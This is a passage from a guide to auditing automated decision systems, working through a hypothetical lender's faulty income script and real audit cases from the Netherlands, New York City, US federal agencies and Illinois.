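Establishing the cause often takes the most work. If the auditors reported only the new payslip design as the cause, the lender could update the document reader to handle that design and leave the script in place. The fault would then return when another employer changed its payslips.

The auditor should say what a fix must achieve and let the lender design it, since an auditor who designs the fix will later have to judge their own work. The lender should also see a draft of the report so that it can correct factual errors. If it still disagrees, the report should include its reply.

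### Grading severity

Grades help the lender decide what to repair first. Three are enough here:

| Grade | Meaning | Example | First action due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A known fault is still giving people wrong decisions | The script invents incomes | Within a day |
| Serious | A safeguard fails, or people can't rely on the reasons they receive | 12% of letters fail the test of their reasons | Within 30 days |
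| Minor | A weakness has no known effect on anyone | The diagram gives a program's old name | By the next audit |

The grade shouldn't depend only on how many people are affected. If the lender refused five people because of their religion, that finding would also be critical, even though the missing incomes affect far more applicants.

### When to advise stopping the system

After a critical finding, the lender has to decide whether to stop using the system. Stopping can also do harm. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) gives the example of the Dutch Social Insurance Bank, which stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets. The Court warned that civil servants then have more manual work and get fewer alerts about possible misuse.

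The auditor should look for a way to end the harm while stopping as few automatic decisions as possible. If the lender stopped them all, staff would have to decide 2,000 applications a week. At ten minutes each, that would take 333 hours, or more than eight full-time officers. Only about 40 applications a week have unreadable payslips, and staff could decide those in under seven hours. The fault causes about five wrongful refusals a week, so the lender should immediately stop automatic decisions on applications with unreadable payslips.

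A complete halt makes sense when nobody can tell which cases a fault affects. For example, if the log had not shown which applications went through the server with the old risk model, the lender would have had to suspect every decision.

The lender makes the final choice. If it rejects the advice, the report should name the person who accepted the risk.

### Wording the overall opinion

An overall opinion should state what the auditor tested, when, and with what result. The lender's might read:

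> From January to April, the system met nine of the 14 agreed criteria and failed four. The auditor could not test the remaining criterion because nobody kept scans of the 4,000 applications that came by post. The most serious failure is that a script generates made-up incomes. These results apply to version 7 of the risk model and to the document reader as it ran on the test dates.

An auditor who calls a system "fair" or "safe" without stating the criterion claims too much. If a random sample of 59 decisions contains no errors, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, but not that the system makes no errors. If a lender withholds most of its logs, the auditor should decline to give an opinion.

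Financial auditors have long written opinions with exceptions. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) gave the finance ministry's 2025 accounts a positive opinion except on two budget items and the completeness of tax receipts. Its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) adds that some uncertainty about tax receipts always remains, because taxpayers supply the figures themselves. The lender's auditor faces a similar permanent uncertainty, because nobody knows whether most refused applicants would have repaid.

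### One grade or separate results?

Few customers will read 14 results for every lender they consider, so simple grades are attractive. The auditing organisation Eticas proposes grades from A to E for fairness, reliability, privacy, security and governance in its draft *AI Audit Leaflet*. Each grade combines several checks, including both calculations and judgements by the auditor.

Combining several checks into one grade can hide a failure. Suppose the lender's reliability grade combines an A for accuracy, an A for consistency and an E for handling missing figures. If A counts as 5 and E as 1, the average is 3.7, which rounds to a B. The draft provides for "floor rules", which could limit this effect. For example, if no area could score more than one grade above its worst check, the lender would get a D for reliability. The leaflet would also show some of the measurements behind the grades.

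Favourable labels can also rest on poor evidence. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 bias audits published under New York City's hiring law. One audit used only test data and marked every result green. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown, and none of that auditor's published audits recorded a failure.

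Separate results are more useful than a single grade to the lender and its regulator, who can't tell from a D for reliability that a script needs to be disconnected. An auditor who publishes a grade for customers should print the worst result next to it.

### Retesting after a repair

The auditor should close a finding only after a new test, although the lender may report it as closed once it has changed the code. The Netherlands Court of Audit follows this rule for government departments and calls a shortcoming solved when the measures work. In its 2025 review, it counted ten shortcomings at the finance ministry, of which three were new, five were still open from earlier years and two were solved.

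The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, a report on the justice ministry, lists what the Court looks for. The minister needs a plan based on an analysis of the causes, with a realistic timetable, enough money and staff, and one person with final responsibility. Someone must monitor progress, the minister must report it accurately to parliament, and the measures must have an effect.

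At the lender, the auditor submits 299 new test applications with unreadable payslips in several designs. If the system decides none of them automatically, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such payslips is below 1%. Three months later, the auditor counts the incomes in the log again to check that exactly $3,150 now appears about ten times a quarter, as it should.

The retest should also cover the steps after the repair. Sending unreadable payslips to staff makes their queue longer, and applications still leave that queue after ten days, whether or not staff have reviewed them. Unless the lender also removes the ten-day limit or hires more staff, some applicants may get a letter before anyone has looked at their payslip.

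### Putting past decisions right

Repairing the script doesn't help people the lender has already refused. The log doesn't distinguish an invented income of $3,150 from a real one, so staff have to recheck all 2,040 cases, which takes 340 hours at ten minutes each. The lender should then reverse the wrongful refusals without asking people to apply again, and compensate those who borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. With an average loss of $1,500, compensating 240 people costs $360,000 for each year the fault lasted. Staff should recheck cases back to the day the fault began, even if that was before the period under audit.

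The 20 or so people the lender wrongly approved need a different remedy. They relied on its decision, so the lender should offer help with repayments they can't afford and not demand the money back early.

The lender should contact people itself, because many won't know that anything went wrong. In a Dutch case that did not involve AI, the justice ministry found at least 867 cases in which a conviction was under the wrong name, and the full number is unknown. The Algemene Rekenkamer pointed out that people can't report the mistake if they don't know that they may wrongly have a criminal record, and it urged the ministry to tell people when a criminal record is created or changed.

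Redress can become very expensive if it comes late. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefits fraud, using a risk profile that treated dual nationality and low income as signs of higher risk. The Algemene Rekenkamer reports that putting this right will cost an estimated €11.6 billion. Spending in 2025 was €1.2 billion below budget because compensation was behind schedule.

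### New York City's hiring law in practice

These steps assume that an audit takes place. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, so it is a good place to see whether a legal requirement is enough to make audits happen.

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers responded to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of some automated hiring tools. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Employers that posted neither may still have been complying, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet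 these conditions, and outsiders can't check. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The law sets no minimum for the impact ratio, which compares a group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. But under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, so publishing one could lead to a lawsuit. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it.

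By November 2024 more audits were available, and Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The sex or race of some applicants was missing in 83% of the audits, and at least one audit used random numbers as applicants' scores.

Missing data can change the result. Let a be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, s the number of those selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all x belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between

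s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x).

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50% of men, for a ratio of 0.9. With 20 more applicants of unknown sex, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The 70% figure rests on an extreme assumption about the unknown applicants. When they assumed instead that these applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

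Enforcement was weak as well. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reviewed the city's work up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, which sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

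The city fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It declined to investigate all the potential violations or to find out why it received so few complaints. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, had already concluded that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. The law did make some evidence public, but most job applicants still can't tell whether anyone has audited the tool that screens them.

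### Government systems in the Netherlands and the United States

The Netherlands Court of Audit chooses which government algorithms to examine, so an agency can't avoid an audit by deciding that the rules don't cover it. In 2022 it tested nine algorithms against basic requirements, and only three met them all. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police had not checked their crime prediction system for bias, and the office responsible for identity data could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photos correctly.

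The Netherlands Court of Audit chose the algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) partly for their risk and their effect on citizens, so these results don't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail. The minister responsible for digitisation promised immediate action on the findings, but the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

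The Court has continued this work. According to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament, it examines three algorithms in each yearly review. In May 2026 it called for improvements to one that customs officers use to check strategic goods passing through the country. Three a year is few compared with the 433 AI systems that 70 government organisations told the Court in 2024 they were using or had used, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

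American federal agencies largely report on themselves. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done by 3 April 2026, the deadline for applying the minimum practices for high-impact AI.

| Agency | Result |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the required fields for 90 uses, and retired four others or moved them back to the stage before deployment |
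| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed the independent review as unfinished |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use, and had not met all requirements for another |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Gave no answer and posted no updated inventory |

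The deadline led agencies to retire some systems and publish more about the rest. But a completed field doesn't prove that anyone carried out a test. Reclassifying a system may be correct, and the two reclassified systems at the Energy Department were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant. But reclassification also removes the duties that applied to a system, so an auditor should examine reclassified systems first.

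New York City has a similar weakness in its own use of AI. A State Comptroller review found that the city relies on its agencies to report the AI tools they use (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026).

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

New York employers hire and pay their own auditors, who must not have a financial stake in the company or in the result. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. *Null Compliance* cites evidence from air-quality monitoring that both outside auditors and the companies they checked had reported false data.

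The lender can reduce this pressure by agreeing to pay a fixed fee for several years, whatever the result. Its board, not the team that runs the system, should choose the auditor, and the auditor should sell the lender nothing else. A regulator could go further by collecting the fees and assigning auditors itself. It could also have a second auditor repeat some of the tests to catch careless or dishonest work.

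A new Illinois law leaves the choice with the company. It applies to developers of the most advanced AI models, not to lenders. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed the law in July 2026 and the audits start on 1 January 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days.

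### Who is qualified?

Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in the safety of advanced models, but it requires no licence or registration. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Accounting firms know how to check a company against stated rules but have yet to build expertise on advanced models into their methods. Specialist laboratories can test models, but they don't usually certify compliance, and many have research ties to the developers.

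Trade groups including NetChoice used the same gap to argue that the audit duty was premature. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that the 2028 start leaves time to prepare. Malackowski and Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company and so stand to gain from such audits, don't consider the gap a flaw in the law. They point out that American securities laws of the 1930s built up a profession of financial auditors.

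Gerchick and colleagues found 11 auditors at work within 16 months of New York City's audit law taking effect, so requiring audits can quickly create a supply of auditors. But many of the audits were poor, and more time won't fix that without standards and someone to enforce them.

According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California will set up a register of AI auditors and ban unregistered ones from offering audits, while working groups draw up standards. Virginia is studying whether to license them. The Coalition campaigns for such laws.

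Until a licence exists, the lender's board can test candidate teams by planting ten known faults in a copy of the system, such as a script that fills in missing incomes, and giving each team a week to find them. A team that finds eight is a better choice than one that finds three, regardless of their certificates.
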